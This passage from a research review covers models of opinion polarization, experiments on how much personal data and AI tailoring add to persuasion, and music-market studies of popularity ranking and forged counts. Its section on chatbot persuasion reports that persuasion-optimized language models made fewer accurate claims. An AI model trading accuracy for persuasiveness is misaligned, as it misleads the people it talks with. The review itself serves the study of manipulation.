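where $\eta$ is the strength of the message and the denominator scales the result back to length one. People who agree with a message move towards it. People who disagree move away.

Suppose two people have opinions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), so they differ on the first topic and agree on the second. Both receive the message (1, 0), which is only about the first topic, with $\eta = 1$. The first broadcast moves their opinions to about (0.83, 0.55) and (−0.83, 0.55), and a second moves them to about (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.95, 0.32). Their overall agreement, measured in the same way, falls from 0.28 to −0.38 and then to −0.80. The sender has driven them apart by sending both the same message, and the topic they agree on now matters less to both.

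Hązła and colleagues prove that if opinions start evenly spread and a sender's messages are all random, the population ends up in two equal camps with opposite views. Two competing senders do not prevent this if their messages are similar enough. A sender who wants as many converts as possible should first gather the largest group of people who can be brought together and only then move them towards the goal. Finding this group is computationally hard, even with full knowledge of everyone's opinions. Detailed data would thus help a strategic sender, but polarization happens without it.

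In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) tested how much the result depends on the model's details. They prove that strong polarization, in which everyone's opinions converge with probability one on a single position or its exact opposite, occurs in several variants of the model, including one where people also influence each other. If all messages are at right angles to one another, as they would be if each dealt with a single separate topic, only a weaker form of polarization occurs. Combining topics in one message, as political campaigns do, therefore seems to matter. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024) finds polarization in a wide class of models where people exchange opinions without any broadcaster.

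A chart whose top item stays the same is a simple case of broadcasting. Dean and Morgenstern show that repeating one item under this rule moves people towards it if they liked it at all to begin with, and towards its opposite if they disliked it. Popularity ranking would keep the majority's favourite on top, so the majority would come to like it strongly and the minority to dislike it strongly. In this model, a service can therefore shift people's preferences without personal data. Having the data would let it show the minority something they already like, and so earn approval from both groups while shifting their preferences.

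The weak point is the assumption that messages people disagree with push their opinions further away. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge research in which contact with opposing views reduced polarization. The user-tampering simulation relied on a similar assumption, so evidence against it would weaken the cases against both planners and broadcasts. The experiments on X are inconclusive on this point. However, the hostile posts that made people feel colder toward the other side came from their own side, which suggests that steering can work without this reaction.

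### Which premises survive

The claim that a rule without personal data cannot aim at a person's weaknesses holds only in a narrower sense. Such a rule cannot single out people with a rare weakness, but it can still influence them along with everyone else. In the calm-and-outrage example, steering everyone is worthwhile only when most of the audience is susceptible. Persuasion experiments can test how much more a tailored message would influence people with a rare weakness.

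Choosing content by popularity count involves no planning, but that offers less protection than it appears to. An operator who uses a count doesn't accept early losses to change people's tastes, so something else has to start the change. Once enough people have changed, though, the count spreads the new taste to the rest. Showing everyone the same list also doesn't rule out planning. An operator who chose that list using a ten-step forecast would again have an incentive to accept early losses in order to change people's tastes.

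These studies do not test whether outsiders can inspect and criticize a public list. The example suggests a limit on such criticism, though, because a list that changes everyone's tastes leaves few unaffected people to object.

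## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

If the best single message persuades people almost as well as one tailored to each person, giving up personal data does little to reduce persuasive power. Researchers can measure the difference by randomly assigning people to see either tailored or common messages and comparing how much their opinions change.

Suppose two messages argue for the same policy to an audience of ten. Message X moves seven people 6 points towards the policy, on a 100-point scale, and the other three 2 points. Message Y moves the seven by 4 points and the three by 5. Sending everyone X produces an average shift of 4.8 points, against 4.3 for Y. Sending each person the message that suits them produces 5.7, so tailoring adds 0.9 points. If $e(u,m)$ is the effect of message $m$ on person $u$, the gain from perfect tailoring is

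$$\operatorname{mean}_u \max_m e(u,m)\;-\;\max_m \operatorname{mean}_u e(u,m)$$

The gain from perfect tailoring is zero if the same message is best for everyone, and it is never negative. But imperfect tailoring can reduce persuasion. A sender who mixed up the two groups would average only 3.4 points, and one who sometimes guesses wrong has to be right about 61 percent of the time to do better than sending everyone X.

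In this example, well-tailored messages beat mismatched ones by 2.3 points but beat the best common message by only 0.9. The smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to give up personal data, but several well-known studies report a different comparison. Even the smaller figure only approximates the advantage over popularity ranking, because the item most people choose may not be the one that persuades them most.

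### Conversations with a chatbot

The largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, the models tried to persuade participants of a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Averaged across versions of the treatment, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

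The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversations. The first added the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it to the model's instructions. The second trained the model on past conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts, such as age, party and ideology. In the third, a separate model used the same information to choose among possible replies. Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than a twentieth of the average effect. No method added more than one point in any of the studies.

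Some changes that needed no personal data added much more than tailoring did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.32 points on two models with publicly downloadable weights, but only 0.63 on commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing each did worse than that simple instruction, although both strategies adapt to the listener.

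The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A ban on personal data would not prevent this loss of accuracy.

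The 0.43 figure is limited because even the "untailored" conversations adapted to the person. The chatbot read the conversation so far before writing candidate replies, and the reward model read it before scoring them. If someone mentioned their rent, the chatbot could answer with an argument about rents whether or not it had a profile. The experiment therefore measured what a profile adds when someone is already explaining their views, which could be much less than what it adds to a message written for nobody in particular.

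Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations to single 200-word messages and found the conversations 41 percent more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, but a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more claims. Experiments with fixed messages are closer to the choice between popularity ranking and personalized optimization, because users cannot converse with a ranked list.

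### One message per person

The best result for tailoring against a strong common message comes from a 2023 study by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed video advertisements about a US citizenship bill and a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people and measured the effect of each one. They then used the results to choose advertisements for over 5,000 new people. Some saw the advertisement that had worked best overall, some saw a random one, and others saw the one that a machine-learning model predicted would work best on people with their characteristics.

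Targeting people by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. The benefit varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

If tailoring to one characteristic is enough, a separate popularity list for each political party could have much of the same persuasive advantage without a detailed record of anyone. Even a list for each town might have some of it, where towns differ in their politics. To remove the advantage, a service would have to stop tailoring to broad groups as well as to individuals.

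*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no such benefit when OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the messages. The researchers collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some messages used one to nine of the recipient's characteristics, some used incorrect characteristics, and some used none. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message added to support for the position it argued for.

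| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The average difference between tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant (P = 0.226), but generic messages were significantly more persuasive on China and NATO. Each extra characteristic added an estimated 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately or stereotyped their members. Either error would make GPT-4 like the sender in the example who guesses wrong too often. They consider their result a lower bound, since later models or other methods might tailor better.

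*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United States, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on what schools teach. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in a generic message, a message tailored to their background, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Nearly all the treatments worked, typically moving opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, but the tailored message did not clearly beat the generic one. The conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly had no clear advantage either, even though it also drew on the person's background information.

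Argyle and colleagues say their experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. The total effect was 3 points, so tailoring could have made the message up to 50% more persuasive without the experiments reliably detecting it. The 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found would have been far too small to detect. Argyle and colleagues' results are evidence against a large gain, but they don't show that tailoring is worthless.

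### Experiments that favour tailoring

The most quoted figure in favour of tailoring, an 81.2 percent increase in the odds of persuasion, comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people argued a randomly assigned side of an issue in a ten-minute online debate against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers then compared how likely participants were to agree more strongly with their opponent's side after the debate.

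The 81.2 percent increase in odds compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human opponent without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent compared with the same human opponents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 percent.

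The original article called that difference significant, with P = 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this value was a calculation error and the correct one is P = 0.07. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2.9 percent reduction in the odds to a 127.6 percent increase, so the result is consistent with no effect. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

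*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cites the larger number as the effect of personalization, and gives that as a reason for personalizing the messages from every model it tests. Its only unpersonalized texts are the controls, which are also neutral, so its design cannot show how much personalization adds.

Studies that match advertisements to personality have more consistent results. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of 1,767 people with very high or very low openness to experience, a personality trait. Participants rated real UK political advertisements about 0.15 to 0.2 points more persuasive on a 5-point scale when the advertisements matched their personality. Warning them about the targeting made almost no difference. So if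 tailoring does give the sender an advantage, labelling it may protect people less than removing the data it relies on.

However, the comparison advertisements were mismatched, so the gain over the best common advertisement was probably smaller. The researchers also asked participants to rate how persuasive the advertisements were, but did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Carrella and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings predict real effects, but acknowledge that others dispute it.

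An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), also relied on ratings. It estimated that reducing the mismatch between advertisement and reader from its median level to zero would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits could influence attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

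Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured real donations. Participants read six short appeals, each for a different cancer research charity, and could split a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals tailored to age, sex, politics and religiosity did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, a tailored appeal received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

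All six appeals competed for the same 10 cents, so part of the gain may have come from money that would have gone to the other charities. The experiment does not show that tailoring makes people more generous overall. It may still be a fair model of a feed, where items compete for limited attention.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these measurements, participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale. Across all the conversations, including those after the researchers had disclosed the sensing, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, also on a 7-point scale, when it had access to the measurements.

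That is a large effect, but the sample was tiny and the confidence interval for the shift in attitudes runs from 0.06 to 1.07. The chatbot with access to the measurements was also the only one instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions too, so a more assertive style may explain some of the difference.

### What might reconcile the results

Studies disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. Tailored messages look strong when compared with mismatched advertisements or human opponents, but their advantage over a good generic message is usually small or too uncertain to establish. The main exception is the study by Tappin and colleagues.

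Tappin and colleagues chose messages by measuring how thousands of people responded to each advertisement, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from a list of characteristics what would appeal to someone. A personalized feed is more like the first method because it learns from people's responses. David Rand, a co-author of the study, told MIT News that a platform advertising products can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting, while political campaigns seldom get such clear feedback. Experiments that use a handful of demographic facts may therefore understate what a large platform could do. None of the experiments described here gave the persuader a long record of one person's past responses.

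"Tailoring" can also mean different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on personalized persuasion as conflicting. It uses an existing scheme with three strategies: signalling that a message is meant for the person, giving people information about themselves, and matching the content to what drives their behaviour. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the person's characteristics, and so did Argyle and colleagues. Their experiments therefore tested whether hidden tailoring improves an argument, and largely excluded any effect of people feeling personally addressed.

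The gain from tailoring also depends on the topic. Hardly any message increased support for renewable energy, which most participants already favoured, so tailoring had little to improve. Tappin and colleagues used the same method on two policies and found different gains. An average over 707 issues could hide some issues where a profile is quite useful.

The most important distinction for manipulation may be between the average person and the most vulnerable. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.43 points, or that one person in fifty moved by 21.5 points and nobody else moved at all. The second case would matter far more to anyone worried about the two anxious viewers in the earlier example, but the average is the same in both. Hackenburg and Margetts compared groups and found that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people.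 They found no significant differences by gender, education, religion or politics. But these categories are broad, and someone's particular fear or compulsion may not correlate with them.

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, show how far an average effect can differ from the effect on a targeted group. They recorded the Facebook advertisements that a sample of Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election and matched the participants to official voting records. The advertisements they classified as voter suppression included calls to boycott the election and false information about voting. People who saw any of these were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who saw none. The estimated difference was 17.3 points among non-White voters in mostly minority counties of closely contested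 states, whom the advertisements disproportionately targeted.

This was not a randomized experiment, and the estimates for some of the smaller groups are imprecise. The overall difference was no longer significant when the researchers limited the comparison group to people who had seen other political advertisements, or to people who had seen no political advertisements. The study also does not separate the value of choosing the audience from the effect of the message. It does suggest that a small average effect is weak evidence that targeting is harmless. The groups it identifies are broad enough that an advertiser could reach many of their members by location.

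### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and involved a single message or conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, but the lasting effect of one conversation is little evidence of what hundreds would do. Argyle and colleagues describe the effect of repeated and longer exposure as an open question. A system that gradually changes someone's preferences, like the planner in the earlier example, might not benefit until the sixth showing, long after a one-message experiment has ended.

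The experiments also gave participants a message and paid them to take part. On a real service, people can scroll past a message, and it can't persuade them if they do. Tailoring may be much better at getting people to watch something than at changing their minds once they watch. If so, persuasion experiments would miss much of its value to a platform. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own results, noting that it is unclear how many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

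The newest models in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues date from spring 2025, and later models may make better use of a person's profile. They may also write better generic messages, so it is hard to predict whether the difference in persuasiveness between tailored and generic messages will grow or shrink.

Compulsive use is a still larger gap in this evidence. The studies measured political opinions, ratings of messages, small donations and voting, but not whether tailoring keeps people watching after they would like to stop, as video C did with the two anxious viewers. The findings may not carry over, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade largely by supplying many factual claims, which work on most people, while a feed can hold someone's attention without arguing for anything. People may also differ more in what keeps them scrolling than in which policy arguments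 persuade them. If so, personal data would add more to compulsion than it added to persuasion in these experiments. Testing this would require randomly varying whether people's feeds used their own history, following them for months and regularly asking whether they wanted to stop.

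## What the artificial music markets showed about popularity and quality

An operator who ranks content by popularity instead of personal data relies on the crowd to pick well. But people copy each other, so the top items may be there because of an early lead. Sales figures can't show how often this happens, because nobody can rerun a real market to see whether a mediocre song that topped the chart would do so again.

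Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by building a music market with several histories. Their website offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to hear from a menu of band names and song titles, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it.

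The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where the menu gave no information about other people. The rest went to one of eight "worlds", where the menu showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody could see the counts in another world.

They ran the design twice. In experiment 1, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid whose order was random for each visitor. In experiment 2, with 7,192 people, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column ranked by popularity, with the most downloaded at the top. Visitors in the independent condition saw the same column in random order.

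The design works only if participants did not already know the songs. To check this, the researchers asked them about three similar bands that were not in the experiment and one that did not exist. About 14 percent said they had heard of the invented band, slightly more than said the same of two of the three real bands.

### Measuring luck

A song's success is its share of all downloads in its world. If song $i$ has $d_i$ downloads and there are $S$ songs, its share is $m_i = d_i / \sum_k d_k$. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are within one world:

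$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i-m_j|}{2S\sum_{k=1}^{S}m_k}$$

It is 0 when all songs have the same share and approaches 1 when a single song out of many takes everything. Unpredictability compares the $W$ worlds with each other. For each song it takes the average difference in share over all pairs of worlds, and then averages over the songs:

$$u_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{W}\sum_{k=j+1}^{W}|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}|}{W(W-1)/2},\qquad U=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}u_i$$

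Suppose three songs have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent in one world and 30, 60 and 10 percent in another. Inequality is 0.33 in both worlds. Unpredictability is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.2, because the first two songs swapped shares. A market can be very unequal but perfectly predictable if the same song wins by a wide margin every time.

The results in the table come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which reports them from the original data.

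| | Grid, no counts | Grid, counts | List, no counts | List sorted by counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1 percent. In the sorted list, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 1.27 percentage points, about 60 percent of the average share. Chance alone would produce some difference between two groups of 700 people. To estimate how much, the researchers split the independent group into two halves 1,000 times, which gave 0.4 percentage points.

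In both experiments, songs' popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. Showing counts in a random grid added 0.10 to the Gini coefficient, while showing them in a sorted list added 0.31. Some of that difference may come from the audience, since recruitment changed between the experiments and the share of women rose from 36 to 74 percent. Each experiment had its own independent group, so this change doesn't undermine the comparisons within each one. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

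### What "best" means here

A song's "quality" in these experiments is its share of downloads in the independent condition. That share depends on the tastes of the people who happened to visit as well as on the song. It does not include critics' judgments or measure whether listening did anyone any good.

The original measure of quality also includes the appeal of a song's title. Visitors in the independent condition chose what to play from names alone, and the median visitor played one song and downloaded none. Krumme and colleagues separated a song's appeal, the chance that someone clicks on it, from the chance that someone who has heard it downloads it. The two were practically unrelated. A song that attracts 4 percent of all clicks and is downloaded by one in five listeners gets as many downloads as a song that attracts 2 percent and is downloaded by two in five, so the two songs are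 equally good by the original measure.

When a study finds that popularity tracks quality, it means that people who see popularity counts choose roughly what they would have chosen without them. A misleading headline can count as high quality by this standard. The music markets can test whether popularity ranking adds errors, but not whether it removes errors that people make independently.

### Counts changed what people tried

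Krumme and colleagues also used this division to find out which step social influence affected. Seeing the counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

Their model of the first step is short. The chance that the next listener plays song $i$ is proportional to

$$V_i\,(\alpha A_i + D_i)$$

where $V_i$ is the advantage of the song's position on the screen, $A_i$ is the appeal of its title and $D_i$ is its current number of downloads. The constant $\alpha$ sets how long titles matter more than counts. The best fit was 900 for the grid and 200 for the sorted list. Since the appeal values add up to one, counts outweigh titles in the model once a world has passed about 900 downloads in the grid, or 200 in the list. The worlds ended with about 1,000 downloads each, so counts dominated most of experiment 2 and hardly any of experiment 1.

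A forger could use an inflated count to bring a song more listeners, but not to make them like it. That protection depends on people being able to judge an item once they have tried it, which takes only a minute or two with a pop song. But readers can't tell that a health claim is false just by reading it. And for the two anxious viewers in the earlier example, watching video C is itself the harm, so a manipulator only has to get them to try it.

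The website also displayed downloads rather than clicks, so visitors could not see how many people had played a song and rejected it. When Krumme and colleagues ran their model of experiment 2 for 100,000 listens instead of the usual 2,500, downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens. The download counts had led listeners away from catchy titles and towards songs that people liked after hearing them. A chart of clicks would have sent listeners back to the catchy titles.

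### Turning the chart upside down

In a follow-up published in 2008, with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts falsified the download counts. They let the counts build up for a while, then inverted them in two worlds. The least popular of the 48 songs appeared at the top with the most popular song's count, the second least popular appeared next with the second-highest count, and so on down the list.

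For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. According to the summary in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021), the best songs recovered in the long run, but the link between appeal and popularity weakened and people downloaded fewer songs overall. The two-step account would predict this fall in downloads, because visitors used their few listens on songs that ranked high on the false chart and liked fewer of them.

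A single forgery thus made the market worse for everyone who used it. It is still surprising that the best songs recovered if songs gain listeners because they are already popular, and researchers have since disagreed about how far such recoveries go.

### Why copying can be rational and still go wrong

The classic explanation of how a crowd settles on the wrong answer is the information cascade, which Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in 1992. A cascade can form even if no one is foolish or conformist.

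Suppose there are two urns. Two thirds of the balls in urn 1 are red, and two thirds of those in urn 2 are blue. Somebody picks an urn by tossing a coin, and people take turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. The first person draws red and says urn 1. The second also draws red and says urn 1. The third draws blue. That person can infer two red draws from the announcements and has seen one blue ball, so the odds are

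$$\frac{(2/3)^2(1/3)}{(1/3)^2(2/3)} = 2 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of urn 1. The sensible guess is urn 1, despite the blue ball. The fourth person is in the same position, because the third would have said urn 1 whatever the colour of the ball. From here on every guess is a copy, and none adds any information. If the urn was really urn 2, the chance that the first two draws were both red was one in nine, and a thousand later guesses won't correct the mistake.

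When real people played the urn game, they gave their own ball more weight than the theory recommends. Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran the game with groups of 20 or 40, and van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, calculated how often the participants followed a wrong majority. They chose the wrong urn 77 percent of the time when around 90 percent of earlier guesses were for it, and 57 percent of the time when around 64 percent were. Relying more on their own ball led them to miss some correct answers, but their guesses kept providing information to the people after them.

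### The condition for lock-in

From such figures, van de Rijt derives a test for when a worse item can stay ahead. Call the worse item A, meaning the one that fewer than half of people would choose without information about others. A keeps its lead only if

$$P(\text{next person chooses A}) \;\ge\; \frac{\text{earlier choices of A}}{\text{all earlier choices}}$$

In his example, 15 percent of people naturally prefer A, but by accident 95 percent of the early choosers picked it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own preferences and to the crowd, 55 percent of them choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. That is still a majority, but it is below 95, so the condition fails. If the two groups are the same size, the next people to arrive see that 75 percent have chosen A, and 45 percent of them choose it. A's share keeps falling until it is back at 15 percent.

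In the earlier example of two equally good videos, each new viewer picked a video with a probability equal to its share of the clicks. That rule is exactly on the boundary of this condition, so an accidental lead lasted forever. If viewers give any fixed weight to their own judgment, however small, the process falls below the boundary and corrects itself.

How long this takes is another matter. Suppose people give the crowd a weight $w$ and their own preferences the rest. If $q$ is A's natural share and $x_0$ its share after the first $n_0$ choices, its expected share after $n$ choices is approximately

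$$x(n) = q + (x_0 - q)\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{-(1-w)}$$

With van de Rijt's figures and 100 early choosers, A loses its majority after about 520 choices if people give the crowd half the weight, and after about 390,000 if they give it nine tenths. People will often have lost interest in a news story or a short video before then. Van de Rijt acknowledges that the correction may take a long time, and that people who can manipulate the counts may profit in the meantime.

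### A second look at the music data

If the music markets were correcting themselves, popularity should have matched quality better as each experiment went on. To test this, van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into a first and a second half. He calculated the rank correlation between the downloads in each half and quality, where 1 would mean that both put the songs in exactly the same order. Because small samples are noisy, he compared each result with the correlation for an equally large sample of people who had seen no counts.

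| | Grid, first half | Grid, second half | List, first half | List, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Lowest world | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds and fell from 0.52 to 0.46 in the other, the third world of experiment 2. In both halves, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere got more downloads in that world than the song that came first in all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt says that this could be noise or a real case of lock-in, and that it conflicts with his claim.

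He concludes that the correction was nearly complete when the experiments ended. That describes the grid well, where the average gap to the benchmark shrank from 0.20 to about 0.01. In the sorted list, which unlike the grid was ranked by popularity, recovery was slower and less even, and the gap shrank only from 0.26 to 0.09.

Part of the early mismatch probably came from limited searching rather than copying. The first visitors had no useful counts and could try only a few of the 48 songs, so many missed the best ones. Later visitors could see which songs others had liked and tried those. If this explanation, which van de Rijt offers in a footnote, is right, social influence helped people find good songs once enough earlier visitors had searched.

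He also reexamined the inverted charts. The inversion had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground. The original leader started at the bottom of a long page, but among the second half of visitors it still got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

This can be consistent with the original finding. If the false counts are 50 for the worse song and 5 for the better one, and the next 40 downloads split 15 to 25, the better song is winning among new visitors. It still ranks lower on the chart because the totals are 65 to 30. Salganik and Watts stress the damage that false counts did during the experiment, while van de Rijt stresses the direction in which the market was heading.

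The two sides also measure different things. Van de Rijt asks whether a worse song can permanently outrank a better one, whereas the unpredictability score concerns the size of each song's share. He accepts that social influence exaggerates differences in quality. In the long simulation by Krumme and colleagues, inequality in the sorted list rose to 0.69 and unpredictability fell only to 0.0083, while in markets without counts it almost vanished. If the model is right, how much attention a song gets still depends on luck even after most of the ranking has settled. This hurts the makers of songs nearly as good as the winner more than it hurts listeners.

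### An experiment run to the end

None of the earlier studies had enough participants to show where the process would settle, so van de Rijt ran a new one with 5,068 people recruited online. They answered seven two-option questions, such as which wallpaper or piece of music they preferred, which film star would make the better president, and which environmental proposal was more promising. He chose pairs that were hard to decide between. Without information about others, between 31 and 41 percent of people picked the less popular option.

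Van de Rijt rigged the starting vote counts shown to most participants, giving the less popular option about 93 percent of the votes. Participants' real choices were then added to these counts. The first hundred people chose the rigged option about half the time, and the next hundred somewhat less. By the end, the better option had a majority for all seven questions. Across roughly 3,500 people per question, the rigged option averaged 38.8 percent of choices, compared with 36.9 percent among people who saw no counts.

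That is strong evidence against lasting damage from early rigged votes, at least when the rigging stops. The number of rigged votes stayed at about 120, so real choices diluted them. But about 13 of the first hundred people picked an option they would otherwise have rejected.

"Correction" here also means only a return to what people would choose by themselves. If video C can hold seven in ten viewers, it is the better item by this definition. An operator who cut its count to push it down would only delay its return to the top, because the process that corrects forged counts would also reverse the operator's change.

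Van de Rijt added one condition that restricted people's choices by showing each participant only the options picked by two randomly selected earlier participants. If both had picked the same option, the participant got it automatically. When option A has 93 percent of earlier choices, about 86 in 100 people are shown only A, and 13 get to choose. In this condition, choices locked in on the worse option for two of the seven questions.

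If $x$ is A's current share and $c$ is the chance that someone who sees both options picks A, then the next choice is A with probability $x^2 + 2x(1-x)c$. This is at least $x$ whenever $c$ is at least one half. So under restricted exposure, the worse item can keep its share if half of the few people who see both choose it. Because of the rigged counts, about half of the first hundred people who saw both did.

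Van de Rijt takes this as evidence that lock-in in real markets comes mainly from limits on what people can find, and much less from a desire to follow the crowd. Popularity ranking could still contribute to lock-in, because it is one of those limits. The 48 songs were all on one page, so a determined visitor could reach the last one in seconds. A service with millions of videos shows only a few at a time, and in practice people can't reach most of the others unless they search for them by name.

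### When a lead of one vote is enough

Other experiments have produced lock-in without hiding anything. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Models of social influence usually assume that a majority's influence grows gradually with its size, but people may also respond to the mere fact that one option is ahead. The marginal majority effect, $M$, is the jump in the chance of choosing an option when it moves from just behind to just ahead.

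Let $d$ be the difference in appeal, meaning how much more often people choose the better option when the two are tied. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the worse option can lock in whenever $M > d$. For example, suppose $d$ is 0.1 and $M$ is 0.2. The worse option then gets 45 percent of new choices at a tie, 35 percent when it is just behind, and 55 percent when it is just ahead. A small lead therefore tends to persist, and the probability of lock-in is at least 13 percent. The winning margin can stay narrow, unlike in the winner-take-all markets that economists usually describe.

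They tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's. In another, run by Michael Macy and colleagues, participants saw a political statement and learned only whether Democrats or Republicans in their world had agreed with it more. For 19 of 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree agreed more in at least one of the separate worlds. Across all three experiments, lock-in occurred for 28 of the 29 questions where $M$ exceeded $d$, and for 5 of the 26 where it did not. Some of the estimates rest on few answers, and the main analysis used the same data to estimate $M$ and to look for lock-in.

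Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that, in van de Rijt's experiment, the questions with a sizeable jump happened to be those where one option was clearly more appealing. They think lock-in would probably have occurred if the options had been closer in appeal. This narrows the earlier conclusion to the claim that counts alone can sustain a worse option as long as it is not much worse.

They also note that an algorithm can create the jump by how it displays ranks. A sorted list does this, since one extra vote can move an item from second place to first. Suppose a share $k$ of viewers choose whichever video is on top, and the rest follow their own taste, with 40 percent of them preferring the worse video. When the worse video is on top, it gets $k + 0.4(1-k)$ of new choices, which is more than half if $k$ exceeds one in six. If only 15 percent prefer it, $k$ has to exceed 41 percent.

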